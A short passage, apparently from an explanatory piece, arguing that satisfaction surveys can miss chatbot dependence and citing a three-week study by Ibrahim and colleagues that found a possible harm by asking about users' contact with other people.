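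A survey about the chatbot could still miss dependence, because people who rely on it heavily may sincerely say they are satisfied. The company would also have to ask about the rest of their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues found a possible harm in their three-week study only because they asked users about their contact with other people.
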